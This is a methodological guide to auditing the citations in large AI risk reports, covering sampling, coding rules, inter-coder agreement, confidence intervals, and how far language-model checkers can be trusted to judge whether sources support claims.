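Two coders and an adjudicator can audit a report with more than a thousand references by checking a random sample of its claims, plus every key claim in the executive summary. If they take 100 random claims and 30 key ones and spend an hour on each, the coders need 260 hours between them, or six and a half working weeks. Nobody seems to have published a protocol for AI reports, but two audits of government documents on health come close:

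- Hui, Sheridan Rains and colleagues (2019), in *The accuracy and accessibility of cited evidence*, took up to 25 statements from each of ten UK policy documents on mental health, 236 in all.
- Marcus, Monaghan and colleagues, in *Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)*, checked all 154 citations of peer-reviewed empirical studies in a US government report on children's health. They rated 75 accurate, 48 partially accurate and 31 inaccurate.

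Marcus and colleagues checked every citation of that kind, so their percentages have no sampling error. But they left out reviews, policy papers and government documents. An auditor of an AI report can't be so selective, because much of the evidence is in preprints and company reports. Hui and colleagues used a more suitable rule, accepting government surveys, statistical reports and independent research reports as direct evidence because these may be the only evidence on a question.

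### Deciding the rules in advance

An audit needs a more specific question than "Is this report reliable?", such as "What share of the report's referenced claims do their references support, and do any main conclusions depend on the claims they don't support?"

The team should register the question, the sampling method, the codebook and the planned calculations before coding anything. Teams usually do this on the Open Science Framework, a public website that records the date. Strict and lenient coding rules give very different error rates, so an auditor who picks the rules after seeing the results can choose which error rate to report.

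A team can still change its plan after registering it, but readers can see what changed. Baethge and Jergas planned to report the share of articles with at least one quotation error. They dropped this because many studies didn't give the figure, and listed the change in their paper. A team can also register decisions about fairness. *Frontier Lag* committed in advance to naming no paper as a bad example.

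It helps to test the codebook before registering it. Hui and colleagues tested theirs on 49 statements and found that it had no category for sources that agree with a claim but give no evidence for it. For instance, one policy document cited a Royal College of Psychiatrists leaflet for the claim that alcohol increases the risk of depression. The leaflet agrees but has no data or references. The team added a "dead-end" category, which eventually held 18 of the 236 statements. They also kept the 49 test statements in the final sample. This saved work, but it meant they had partly fitted the rules to cases they would later score. An AI auditor could avoid this by practising on an earlier edition of the same report.

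### What counts as one claim?

The simplest unit to code is a pair of one claim and one of its references. A sentence with two claims and three references at the end has six pairs. Coders judge each pair separately, then decide whether each claim's references together support it. The team can then publish separate rates for pairs and claims.

When references are bundled together, readers often can't tell which source supports which claim. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) labeled this problem separately in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, and it was their most common type of error, affecting 417 of 3,063 citations. They found errors in 39% of citations, but the figure would have been 26% without counting this type. Bundles are common in AI reports, so auditors should count unclear bundles separately from unsupported claims.

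Parts of a sentence that could be separately true or false are separate claims, but the team needs a few more rules for splitting:

- Treat an explanation as a separate claim.
- Keep hedges, dates and conditions with the figure they qualify.
- Leave out recommendations, definitions and references that only suggest further reading.

Coding a finding and its explanation as separate claims can change the verdict. One document that Hui and colleagues checked claimed that psychosocial assessment is associated with lower rates of self-harm because it makes people more likely to get suitable therapy. The cited study did find less repeated self-harm, but its authors wrote that they didn't know why, and that referral to specialist services was not the reason. Hui and colleagues coded the whole sentence as a major error. If the sentence is split in two, the source fully supports the finding but contradicts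 the explanation.

### Drawing the sample

Suppose a report has 1,200 references and 2,000 pairs in five chapters. A computer can draw the same proportion of pairs from each chapter:

| Chapter | Pairs in the chapter | Pairs in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 600 | 30 |
| Misuse | 500 | 25 |
| Accidents | 400 | 20 |
| Jobs | 300 | 15 |
| Safeguards | 200 | 10 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **100** |

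Hui and colleagues picked their statements by hand, without opening the sources first, and acknowledged that this could have introduced bias. They thought a random draw was impractical with their resources, but a short program can make it practical by listing every reference number in the text with the sentence around it. An audit team then has to split only the sentences it draws into separate claims. If a drawn reference number has two claims attached, the coders check both, so every pair of claim and reference has the same chance of selection. The team should publish the list and the settings of the random draw so that others can repeat it.

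Auditors should sample citations from the text rather than sources from the reference list. Mogull mentions a reference that one article cited 13 times. Sampling from the reference list gives that source the same chance of selection as one cited once, and the auditor then has to choose which of the 13 citations to check. This choice arose in ten of the medical studies in Mogull's review. Four recorded the worst error they found for each reference, one recorded the mildest, one used the first mention, and four didn't explain what they did. Recording the worst error raises the reported error rate even if the coders judge every citation correctly.

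Sampling by chapter reduces the risk that an unlucky draw will skew the results. Mogull compares two studies of orthopaedic journals that reported error rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. In the two journals that both studies covered, the rates were nearly the same (22.8% and 20.0% in one, 15.8% and 16.2% in the other), so the overall gap probably came from the other journals each study chose. The chapters of an AI report have different writers and could differ just as much. But ten pairs are far too few to estimate a chapter's error rate. If two of the ten fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%, so the team shouldn't use these samples to rank chapters.

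The team should then add every key claim in the executive summary. If the summary has no references, the team should first match each claim to the body of the report. Results for these key claims should be reported separately from those for the random sample. If 12 of the 100 random claims and 9 of the 30 key claims fail, the failure rates are 12% and 30%, and the combined rate of 16% doesn't describe either the whole report or its summary.

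A sample of claim-reference pairs can't include claims without a reference. Baethge and Jergas found no study that measured how often authors omit a needed reference. Coders can record "no reference" for at least the key claims and count these cases separately.

### The codebook

| Field | Codes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Found, found with wrong details, not found | Finish the agreed searches before choosing "not found" |
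| Support | Full, partial, none, contradicted, inaccessible | Judge only the cited source, including its tables and appendices |
| Chain length | Number of documents from the cited source to the root source | 1 if the cited source is the root source, "dead end" if there is no evidence to reach |
| Root source type | Journal or conference paper, preprint, company document, official record, other | Note who employed the authors and who paid |
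| Independence | Own evidence, or shared root source | Compare all the references for the claim |
| Drift | None, number, scope, both | Note where in the chain it happened |
| Date | When the evidence was collected, when the source came out, which version the coder read | Record all three |
| Importance | Key, supporting, background | Rate before opening the source |

Giving each pair a single label would be quicker but would lose information. Sarol and colleagues ranked their eight labels by seriousness, so a citation that was both unsupported and indirect got only the more serious label. Baethge and Jergas recommend letting coders record more than one error per citation. The five studies in their review that did this found an average of 1.15 errors per faulty citation.

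Separate fields also distinguish works that can't be found from those the coder couldn't read. Some medical researchers count a fabricated reference as "inaccessible", along with broken links. In this codebook, "inaccessible" means that the work exists but the coder couldn't read it, and the verdict on the claim is "not assessed". If nobody can find the work, the reference gets "not found" for existence and "none" for support.

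Marcus and colleagues used one category, "inaccurate", both for sources that contradict a claim and for sources that are unrelated to it. The health report, which had both kinds, stated that removing the tonsils and adenoids of children with sleep apnoea "conferred no benefit in trials", but the cited study reported improvements in symptoms, behaviour and overall health. The report also cited a study of vaccination mistakes, such as storing vaccines wrongly, for a claim about why health workers don't report adverse reactions. The first study is evidence against the claim about tonsils, but the second didn't look into reporting, so the claim about health workers might well be true.

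"Partial" needs the clearest rule, because coders will be tempted to use it whenever they are unsure. One option is to require the coder to write a narrower or weaker sentence that the source supports. If the coder can't, the code is "none" or "contradicted". For example, the health report said that a food-safety system made work harder for small producers, and cited a study without mentioning that it was about the Romanian meat industry. If the study found this effect there, a coder could write "The system has made work harder for small meat producers in Romania" and choose "partial" with scope drift.

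### Three invented claims

Suppose the sample includes these claims:

- **Claim A:** "An AI tutor raised pupils' maths scores by 8%." The reference is a think-tank brief with the same figure, which cites a trial by the tutor's maker. The claim's other reference, a news story, leads to the same trial.
- **Claim B:** "Watermarks reliably identify AI-written text." The cited conference paper reports that a detector missed 69 of 100 watermarked passages.
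- **Claim C:** "Voice-cloning fraud doubled in 2025." The cited source is a banking association's annual count for one country. It received 410 reports in 2024 and 790 in 2025, the year it introduced an online reporting form.

| Field | A. AI tutor | B. Watermarks | C. Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Found | Found | Found |
| Support | Full | Contradicted | Partial, after a disagreement |
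| Chain length | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Root source type | Company document | Conference paper | Other (industry records) |
| Independence | Shared root source | Own evidence | Own evidence |
| Drift | None | None | Scope |
| Date of evidence | 2024 | 2025 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Importance | Key | Key | Supporting |

Claim A passes the support test, although both of its references rest on one trial by a company that sells the product. A codebook with only a "support" field would give it the same code as a claim backed by two independent trials.

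Claim C is the borderline case. One coder chooses "full" because 790 is 1.93 times 410, which is close enough to double. The other chooses "partial" because the source counts reports, not frauds, and covers one country. The adjudicator asks whether readers would believe something different if the claim were narrowed to "Reports of voice-cloning fraud to one country's banks nearly doubled in 2025." The adjudicator decides they would, because the online form could have increased reporting without any increase in fraud, so the final code is "partial". The team records the disagreement, and readers who find the decision too harsh can recalculate the result.

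Ambiguous citations can outnumber the clear failures. *MyCites*, a proposal for reporting inaccurate citations, describes a study of 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% of them, the source didn't support the statement at all. In another 11.1%, the source was open to more than one interpretation, sometimes including the opposite of the authors' own.

### Double coding and adjudication

The two coders should work separately and copy the relevant passage from the source next to the claim. A supplement to a psychology audit, *Additional Examples of Citation Coding Procedures Taken from Target Articles*, puts the supporting text after each claim. This takes longer but lets other people catch the coders' mistakes. Hui and colleagues made one in a table of examples. A policy document reported mental health problems in 70% of drug users and 86% of alcohol users in treatment, while its source gave 75%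 and 85%. The coders' note corrects the first figure but gets the second backwards ("86% of alcohol users not 85%"). Readers can spot the error only because the table also quotes the source.

Practice helps coders agree, though perhaps less than one would hope. Sarol and colleagues had five life-sciences students code citations of the same ten papers and then discuss some of the results. Their average agreement on the type of error rose from a kappa of 0.18 in that round to 0.31 in the next. Two of the eight labels, for oversimplified and unsubstantiated claims, differed mainly in how serious the problem was. The students also weren't specialists in the papers' subjects. A small team would probably do better with fewer labels and more examples of each.

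Having two people code every claim doubles the work, so Hui and colleagues had their second reviewer independently check only a third of the statements. They didn't publish an agreement figure. Marcus and colleagues had two people code every citation, and rotated the pairs so that each of the four coders worked about equally often with each of the others. For a sample of about 130 claims, double-coding everything makes sense.

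When coders disagree, they should discuss the case and send it to the adjudicator if they still can't agree. Marcus and colleagues had no adjudicator and gave unresolved citations the less critical code, so their figures for miscitation are a lower bound. Navaie takes a stricter approach when scoring the research practices of AI safety papers, and prefers the lower of two scores unless there is explicit evidence for the higher one. Either rule is defensible if the team registers it, but the choice can greatly affect the results.

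### Does 84% agreement mean the coders are reliable?

Suppose two coders check 100 claims with one reference each, and sort them into "supported" and "unsupported":

| | Coder 2: supported | Coder 2: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: supported** | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| **Coder 1: unsupported** | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| **Total** | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 84 of the 100 claims. Three of the medical studies that Mogull reviewed reported similar agreement, between 83% and 90%. But most claims in this sample are supported, so two people would agree on many of them even if neither had read the sources. A coder who marked every claim "supported" would agree with Coder 1 on 78 of them.

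Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Each coder marks 78% of claims as "supported". If they chose at random at that rate, both would choose "supported" for 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.608 of the claims and "unsupported" for 0.22 × 0.22 = 0.048. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, 0.657. The observed agreement is 0.84, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.657) / (1 − 0.657), or about 0.53. The coders achieved just over half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A coder who marked every claim "supported" would get a kappa of zero.

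In the table, at least one coder marked 30 claims as unsupported, but both coders marked only 14 of these. The report's error rate is 14% if the team counts only the claims that both coders marked as unsupported, and 30% if it counts every claim that either coder did. A reader who sees only "84% agreement" wouldn't guess that the error rate could double depending on how the adjudicator settles the 16 disagreements.

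Kappa is imprecise with 100 claims, and the 95% interval here runs from roughly 0.32 to 0.74. It also depends on the mix of claims. If the coders had agreed on 42 supported and 42 unsupported claims, with the same 16 disagreements, kappa would be 0.68. Auditors should therefore publish the whole table.

Kappas from different audits may not be comparable. Marcus and colleagues report a kappa of 0.69 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.78), but it is weighted, so a disagreement between "accurate" and "inaccurate" counts more than one between neighbouring categories. They rightly calculated it from the codes chosen before the coders discussed them, because discussion removes the disagreements that kappa measures.

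### Coders with opinions

A coder who has warned about AI for years may be generous to a report that gives similar warnings, and a sceptic may be harsh. To limit this bias, the team should pair coders who disagree about AI risk, and both should declare their views, employers and friendships with the report's writers when the team registers the audit. Coders should not code claims that cite a friend or a rival. Removing the report's title and authors from the coding sheet won't help much, since anyone qualified to do the work will probably recognise a well-known report from a sentence or two.

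Kappa won't reveal this kind of bias. Suppose the 16 disagreements were split 15 to 1 instead of 8 to 8, with Coder 1 nearly always the stricter. Agreement would still be 84%, and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.55. But Coder 1 would have failed 29 claims and Coder 2 only 15. The team should compare those totals after the first 20 or 30 claims, while there is still time to find out why they differ.

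Expertise can also bias a coder. A specialist may pass a claim because she knows it is true, even though the cited source doesn't mention it, so under the codebook only the cited source counts. Someone from outside the field may fail a good citation because they don't recognise that two technical terms mean the same thing. Most of the medical studies avoided this problem by staying within one specialty and using coders who worked in it. No pair of coders will be expert in everything an AI risk report covers, from virology to labour economics, so coders need a way to mark a claim "can't judge" and ask a specialist.

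### Paywalls and changed pages

Hui and colleagues could not obtain 11 of their sources (4.7%), even with university access. One was a "Sawyer et al. 2007" that the policy document cited in a box but left out of its reference list. A team without a university library would have been unable to access many more.

Coders shouldn't replace a claim with another random draw because its source is inaccessible. Private company data and expensive reports may support the claims that cite them more or less often than open sources do, and replacing those claims would hide any difference. It is better to report how much the inaccessible sources could change the error rate. If 12 of 100 claims are unsupported and another 8 have inaccessible sources, the error rate among the claims coders could check is 12 out of 92, or 13%. The rate for the whole sample would be 12% if all eight inaccessible sources supported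 their claims, and 20% if none did.

Web pages can change after a report cites them, which can mislead coders. For example, a coder who checked a February 2026 report against METR's time horizons as corrected in March could mark an accurate claim as number drift.

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, often has an older version. Coders should look for the copy closest to the date when the report's writers stopped collecting evidence, which was December 2025 for the 2026 Safety Report. If they find only a later version and it doesn't match the claim, they should code the claim as "inaccessible" and note the change.

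The team should save a copy of every source on the day they first open it, record the address and date, and submit the page to the Wayback Machine. Both coders can then read the same text, and the audited body can see the version they used. Copyright usually prevents the team from publishing whole articles, but they can publish the short passage that supports each coding decision, with its page number.

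### How precise is a sample of 100?

Suppose the coders can read every source in the sample, and 12 of the 100 claims turn out to be unsupported. A different random 100 might have had 9 or 16. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the rate in the whole report:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of unsupported claims (0.12), n is the sample size (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is centered at 0.134 and extends 0.064 on either side, from 7.0% to 19.8%.

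A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 5.6% to 18.4%, but it is very inaccurate when failures are rare. If none of the 100 sampled claims failed, it would give an interval of 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the other 1,900 were certain to be good. The Wilson interval for that result is 0% to 3.7%.

The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many claims. With 48 unsupported claims in 400, the interval is 9.2% to 15.6%. That would add 600 hours of double coding. The extra work is worthwhile if somebody needs to compare two reports with similar error rates, but not if the purpose is to find out whether the rate is nearer 10% or 40%. (Both formulas assume that the sample is a small part of the report. A sample of 400 would be a fifth of the 2,000 pairs, which makes the true interval about a tenth narrower.)

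The interval accounts only for sampling error. In the kappa example, the choice of how to settle disagreements could move the result from 14% to 30%, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. A team with 600 spare hours might do better to spend some of them improving the codebook.

### Which conclusions still follow?

An error rate treats every claim alike, so a report could have a low one and still lose its main recommendation. When the Dutch environment agency PBL examined a report by the UN's climate panel, it asked whether any errors would undermine the main conclusions, as PBL's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* explains. An auditor can do this in four steps:

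1. Before anyone opens a source, list the report's main conclusions and the claims that each one needs.
2. After coding, cross out the claims with no support and those that their sources contradict. Replace each partly supported claim with the narrower sentence the coder wrote down.
3. Look for other claims in the report that could do the same job.
4. Ask someone who didn't do the coding whether each conclusion still follows.

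Auditors have to list the important claims before checking them, because people who know that a claim has failed may judge it more or less important depending on what they think of the report.

Suppose the report with the three invented claims makes these recommendations:

| Recommendation | What it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Require watermarks on AI-written text | Claim B | No longer follows |
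| Make banks confirm large transfers by a second method | Claim C, and court records of large losses from voice cloning | Still follows |
| Pay for AI tutors in every school | Claim A, and an estimate of the cost | Still follows, but depends on one trial by the seller |

The recommendation to banks still holds because the court records are enough to support it without the trend. If the report had argued that banks must act within a year because fraud is doubling annually, it would need claim C, not just the narrower version. The recommendation on tutors passes the test without losing a claim, but its evidence is weak, and it may be the recommendation a finance minister should worry about most. An auditor should report that weakness as well as the failed claim about watermarks.

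The random sample will miss most of the claims that any one conclusion depends on, so it can't show on its own that a conclusion is well supported. The team therefore checks every key claim. If an important claim appears in the body of the report but not in the summary, the team should add it to the list of key claims.

Some errors matter only in combination. The US health report stated that ear tubes "did not reduce infections in trials" and used this as evidence that common surgeries cause harm without benefit. The cited trial had compared tubes with antibiotics and found that tubes did no better on the main measure. Marcus and colleagues thought that omitting the comparison might not have been serious by itself. But elsewhere the report warned that doctors overprescribe antibiotics and that these drugs cause serious harm. A parent who read both passages could conclude that a child with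 repeated ear infections should have neither treatment. The trial couldn't support that conclusion because it had no untreated group. Coders who check one claim and its citation at a time can easily miss this, so someone on the team should also read the whole report.

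## Can language models do the checking?

Language models can do part of the checking. In tests from 2025 and 2026, software found nearly every citation in a document and fetched most of the sources that were free to read, but its verdicts on whether a source supports a claim were right only about seven times in ten. That is accurate enough for deciding what people should read first, but not for publishing the verdicts as findings. Software can also help estimate a report's error rate if people code enough claims by hand to measure how often the software is wrong.

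### From finding claims to judging them

An automated checker has to extract the claims, fetch each source, find the relevant passage, judge whether it supports the claim, and follow the next citation. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, tested a tool that does everything except the last step, using an OpenAI model from the GPT-5.6 series:

| Step | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
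| Find sentences with citations | 1,703 sentences | Found all 578, with 12 false alarms |
| Fetch the full text | 992 references | 571 fetched (58%) |
| Find the right passage | 64 claims with abstracts, 65 with full papers | 98% in abstracts, 68% in full papers |
| Judge support | 100 citations | 72–73% right with passages chosen by people, 59–64% with passages chosen by the tool |
| All steps together | 145 claim–source pairs from eight manuscripts | 71% right |

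A simple program can find citations by looking for bracketed numbers and names. Working out which part of a sentence each reference belongs to is harder, and the tool got this right 86% of the time.

How often the tool can fetch a cited source depends on the field. It got 86% of computer-science references but only 35% of biomedical ones, and more than half of those it missed had no free copy anywhere. AI reports cite many computer-science preprints, which helps, but they also cite company web pages and news stories, whereas the tool looks for PDFs of papers. Paywalls can also make the tool reject claims wrongly. Some reviewers who tried it noticed that it had downloaded only the free opening pages of an article and then marked the claim "not supported", when it should have warned that the source was inaccessible. A better language model wouldn't fix this, because it couldn't get past the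 paywall either. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes missing full texts as the main obstacle to higher accuracy.

A failed search doesn't prove that a source is fabricated. In an example from *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), GPT-5 couldn't find a court opinion in a free legal database. It then searched the web, found a court filing that quoted the opinion, and correctly concluded that the opinion's absence from the database didn't prove it was fake.

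The tool takes a median of 11 minutes to check a manuscript with about 40 references. At that rate, it would check the 2026 Safety Report's 1,451 references in six or seven hours, compared with 18 working weeks for a person.

### How good are the verdicts?

The person who coded the 145 pairs apparently marked 118 of them as "supported", so a program that gave that answer every time would have scored 81%, compared with the tool's 71% in the table. In most of its mistakes, the tool was too cautious, answering "partially supported" where the person had chosen "supported". These mistakes are tolerable if people read the flagged claims, but they would inflate a published error rate.

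Models also do much better on artificial tests than on real citations. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same 2025 models on SciFact, a collection of expert-written claims paired with abstracts, and on 222 of the real journal citations that Smith and Cumberledge had checked. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of errors it catches, and averaged it over three possible verdicts. Without extra training, the best score was 85% on SciFact and 43% on the real citations. No model scored above 25% on the faulty citations alone.

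Probably fewer than 30 of the 222 citations were faulty, so these scores are rough. But the types of mistake are worrying for an auditor because they let number drift and scope drift through. One abstract reported that the number of Nigerian-trained doctors in the United States had grown more than that of any other group from sub-Saharan Africa, and a model accepted it as support for the claim that these doctors were the largest group. Models also overlooked conditions and had trouble with units.

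Language models look better at checking when they are compared with people. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, which splits a chatbot's medical answer into statements and has a model check each one against the cited sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30% of the statements. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), which covers an earlier version, reports that the checking model agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

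*Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result. Three people coded 100 claim–source pairs on a five-point scale, then discussed them until they agreed. Their initial codes matched the agreed ones in 54, 57 and 69 cases, while labels from a panel of language models matched in 74. But an audit team would publish its agreed codes, because discussion removes individual slips, and the models differed from the agreed codes in about a quarter of cases. The result therefore doesn't show that models can replace a pair of human coders.

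| Test | Task | Sample | Who set the right answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Check chatbots' medical statements against their sources | 800 questions, 58,000 pairs | Doctors, for a subset | About 30% of GPT-4o's statements unsupported |
| Haan | Choose among four verdicts | 112 citations | GPT-4.1 | 66% right |
| Huang and colleagues | Choose among three verdicts on real journal citations | 222 citations | Smith and Cumberledge | F1 of 43% at best without extra training |
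| Jin and colleagues | Choose among three verdicts, mostly from abstracts | 14,274 pairs | Five existing datasets | 72–74% right for large models |
| Mocan and colleagues | Run the whole tool on manuscripts | 145 pairs | One person | 71% right |

Most of these models are well behind today's best, so newer models should score higher. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer keys. Jin and colleagues examined 200 apparent mistakes by their own models and concluded that in 139 the model's answer was acceptable or the claim was badly written.

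They also ran a small model on 6,152 clinical guidelines, with about 57,000 pairs of statements and sources. It flagged roughly 2,700 of the pairs (about 5%) as contradictions. Two people reviewed 100 flags and confirmed 32. One guideline said that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit over those weeks.

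Publishing all the flags would have wrongly accused guideline writers about two times in three. But perhaps 900 of the 2,700 flagged pairs are real contradictions, and reading 2,700 pairs is far less work than reading 57,000. The reviewers looked only at flagged pairs, so the number of contradictions the model missed is unknown.

### Following the next citation

Citation chains are harder to check automatically because mistakes accumulate. If a checker is right 71% of the time at each link, and its mistakes are independent, it will get every link right in about half of two-link chains and about a third of three-link chains.

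Researchers have begun to build tools that use language models to trace citations. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a prototype that shows readers the passages behind an AI answer and then the sources those passages cite. The prototype needed some human supervision and was too slow to use in a real search engine. *AgentHop* (2026) tests whether models can answer questions by following citations from one paper to a second and then to a third.

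Stopping at the first link is also risky when teams of AI agents write reports. In a case from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a research agent's notes cited a page for statistics that weren't on it, and the agent that assembled the final report copied the statistics and the citation accurately.

### Citing more evidence is not citing better evidence

A model can also write the whole audit report. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested how well such reports use evidence. Yoo had a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write 600 reports, ten on each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For each passage, the instructions stayed the same but the supplied evidence varied.

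"Surface" evidence consisted of notes on the passage and sentences picked from it. "Internal" evidence came from tools that try to describe what happens inside another model as it reads the passage. As a control, Yoo also supplied internal evidence from the wrong case without telling the model. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5:

| Evidence supplied | Citations per report | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Misuse of evidence |
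|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 3.87 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 10.13 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 2.50 |
| Internal, from the wrong case | 9.65 | 3.63 | 2.67 | 5.00 |

Reports with irrelevant evidence had almost as many citations as those with relevant internal evidence. The number of citations seems to depend largely on how much there is to cite, since the internal packages had about 20 entries and the surface packages about three. The misuse scores are less informative than they look, because internal evidence can't be misused in a report written without it, and almost any use of evidence from the wrong case counts as misuse. The fall in grounding is better evidence that the extra citations did harm.

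Surface and internal evidence combined scored about the same as surface evidence alone on correctness and grounding, and slightly higher on usefulness (4.92 against 4.68).

The control also produced 39 reports that were mostly right about the policy but relied heavily on irrelevant evidence. Only three included a warning that the evidence was weak. Someone who checked only whether the conclusions sounded sensible would have passed many of the 39. Yoo tested one small model, so a better model might detect the mismatch.

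Auditors can use the same control before trusting a checker. They can swap the sources of 50 claims at random and count how many claims the checker still marks as supported. A swapped source is much easier to catch than a claim that leaves out a condition stated in its source, so a bad score is a reason not to use the checker, while a good score is only weak evidence that it is reliable.

### A wiki that checks itself

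Longterm Wiki, which covers people, organisations and publications in AI safety and related fields, runs automated checks on its own records. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* gives these totals, with the listed checks dated 29 April 2026:

| Result | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 7,562 | 74% |
| Has issues | 1,363 | 13% |
| Couldn't be verified | 1,314 | 13% |
| **Total** | **10,239** | **100%** |

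The wiki also reports an "accuracy rate" of 98%, which is the number of confirmed records divided by the number confirmed, contradicted (141) or outdated (28). This leaves out all 1,314 records the software couldn't verify, including 265 with dead links. It also seems to leave out nearly 1,200 of the records with issues, apparently those that their sources only partly support. The software confirmed 85% of the records it could check and 74% of all records. The wiki prints its formula, but a reader who sees "98%" will probably think only one record in 50 has a problem.

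*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits AI research systems. Its headline rate counts both confirmed mismatches and claims that nobody could verify, and it also reports the two separately. In one project, the team's own system made 43 claims about earlier research, of which one was a mismatch and four were unverifiable, a rate of 11.6%. The wiki's formula, which leaves out unverifiable claims, would give an accuracy of 97% for the same results.

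The wiki also gives no error rate for the checker behind its counts. One publication marked "contradicted" has the title "Noc0XHBqf4", which looks like a piece of a web address. The software probably flagged a real problem, but a person would call it a garbled record, not a false claim. Two footnotes are marked "contradicted" with only 30% confidence.

### Correcting the machine's count

Suppose a report has 2,000 pairs of claims and references, and a machine flags 20% of them as unsupported. The true rate could be higher or lower, because some flags are false alarms and some unsupported claims have no flag. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring both kinds of mistake on a subsample that people have coded. Suppose they code 300 pairs, drawn at random:

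| Human verdict | Flagged by the machine | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Supported | 26 | 234 | 260 |
| **Total** | **60** | **240** | **300** |

*Sensitivity* is the share of unsupported claims that the machine flags, here 34 out of 40, or 0.85. *Specificity* is the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, here 234 out of 260, or 0.90. The *flag rate* is the share of all claims that it flags. Flags come from both groups of claims:

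flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this case that is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75, or about 13%. The report has about 267 unsupported pairs, not 400.

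The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. With a specificity of 0.85 instead of 0.90, it would be 7%, and at 0.80 it would be zero. Below that, the formula gives an impossible negative rate. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendations. One specificity in that study was based on only three hand-labelled examples, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to only slightly more than 1, meaning the machine is barely better than guessing.

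The formula may not be worth using for a single report. The 300 hand-coded pairs alone give a rate of 13% (40 out of 300), plus or minus about 4 percentage points. Applying the formula to the other 1,700 pairs gives a margin of about 5 points, because it adds the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity.

The formula is more useful when a team codes one sample and then runs the same checker on several reports. This works only if the checker makes mistakes at the same rate in each report, but a checker tested on open preprints about AI capabilities could do much worse on paywalled articles about employment.

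*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes a method that suits a single report better. It starts with the hand-coded rate in the sample and raises it if the machine flags a larger share of claims in the rest of the report, or lowers it if the machine flags a smaller share. The adjustment is part of the difference between the machine's two rates. With the numbers above, using this method with 300 hand-coded pairs would be about as precise as coding 460 pairs by hand. At an hour per pair for each of two coders, that would save about 320 hours.

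### Dividing the work

| Step | Machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| Extract claims | List every sentence with a citation | Split sentences into claims and choose the key ones |
| Fetch sources | Search, download and save dated copies | Get paywalled sources and confirm that missing ones don't exist |
| Find passages | Suggest passages, copied word for word | Read the text around them, and search again if nothing turns up |
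| Judge support | Put the most suspicious claims first | Code all key claims, a random sample, and every flag before publishing it |
| Follow citations | Suggest the next document | Decide whether the evidence is first-hand |

A simple program should confirm that each suggested passage appears in the source, since language models can invent quotations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) used this check on every quotation that its tools reported. The random sample must include claims that the model didn't flag, or nobody will know what it missed.

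Coders should also finish their own coding before they see the machine's answer. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the machine's answer, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with it. That would make the machine look more accurate than it is.

The hardest problem is that the checker may share the mistakes of a model that helped to write the report. Suppose a writer asks a model to summarise a paper, and the summary leaves out that the experiment used only one chatbot. A similar model may overlook the same omission when it checks a claim based on that summary, and mark the claim as supported. Haan's test has a related weakness because it treated GPT-4.1's answers as correct, so a model that gave the same answers, including any mistakes, would have scored 100%.

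Using a checker from a different company may help, though models trained on much the same text could still miss the same errors. There is little evidence on how large the problem is. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge was, if anything, stricter with output from its own vendor's model, but that comparison covered only 14 items.

Shared mistakes can also make the correction formula inaccurate. If a team measures sensitivity on errors in older papers that people wrote unaided, the checker may catch 85% of them but far fewer of the errors that a similar model introduced. The formula would then make the report look better than it is. The hand-coded sample should therefore come from the report under audit, and the coders should read the sources without a model's summary.

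## What happened when the climate panel's report was audited?

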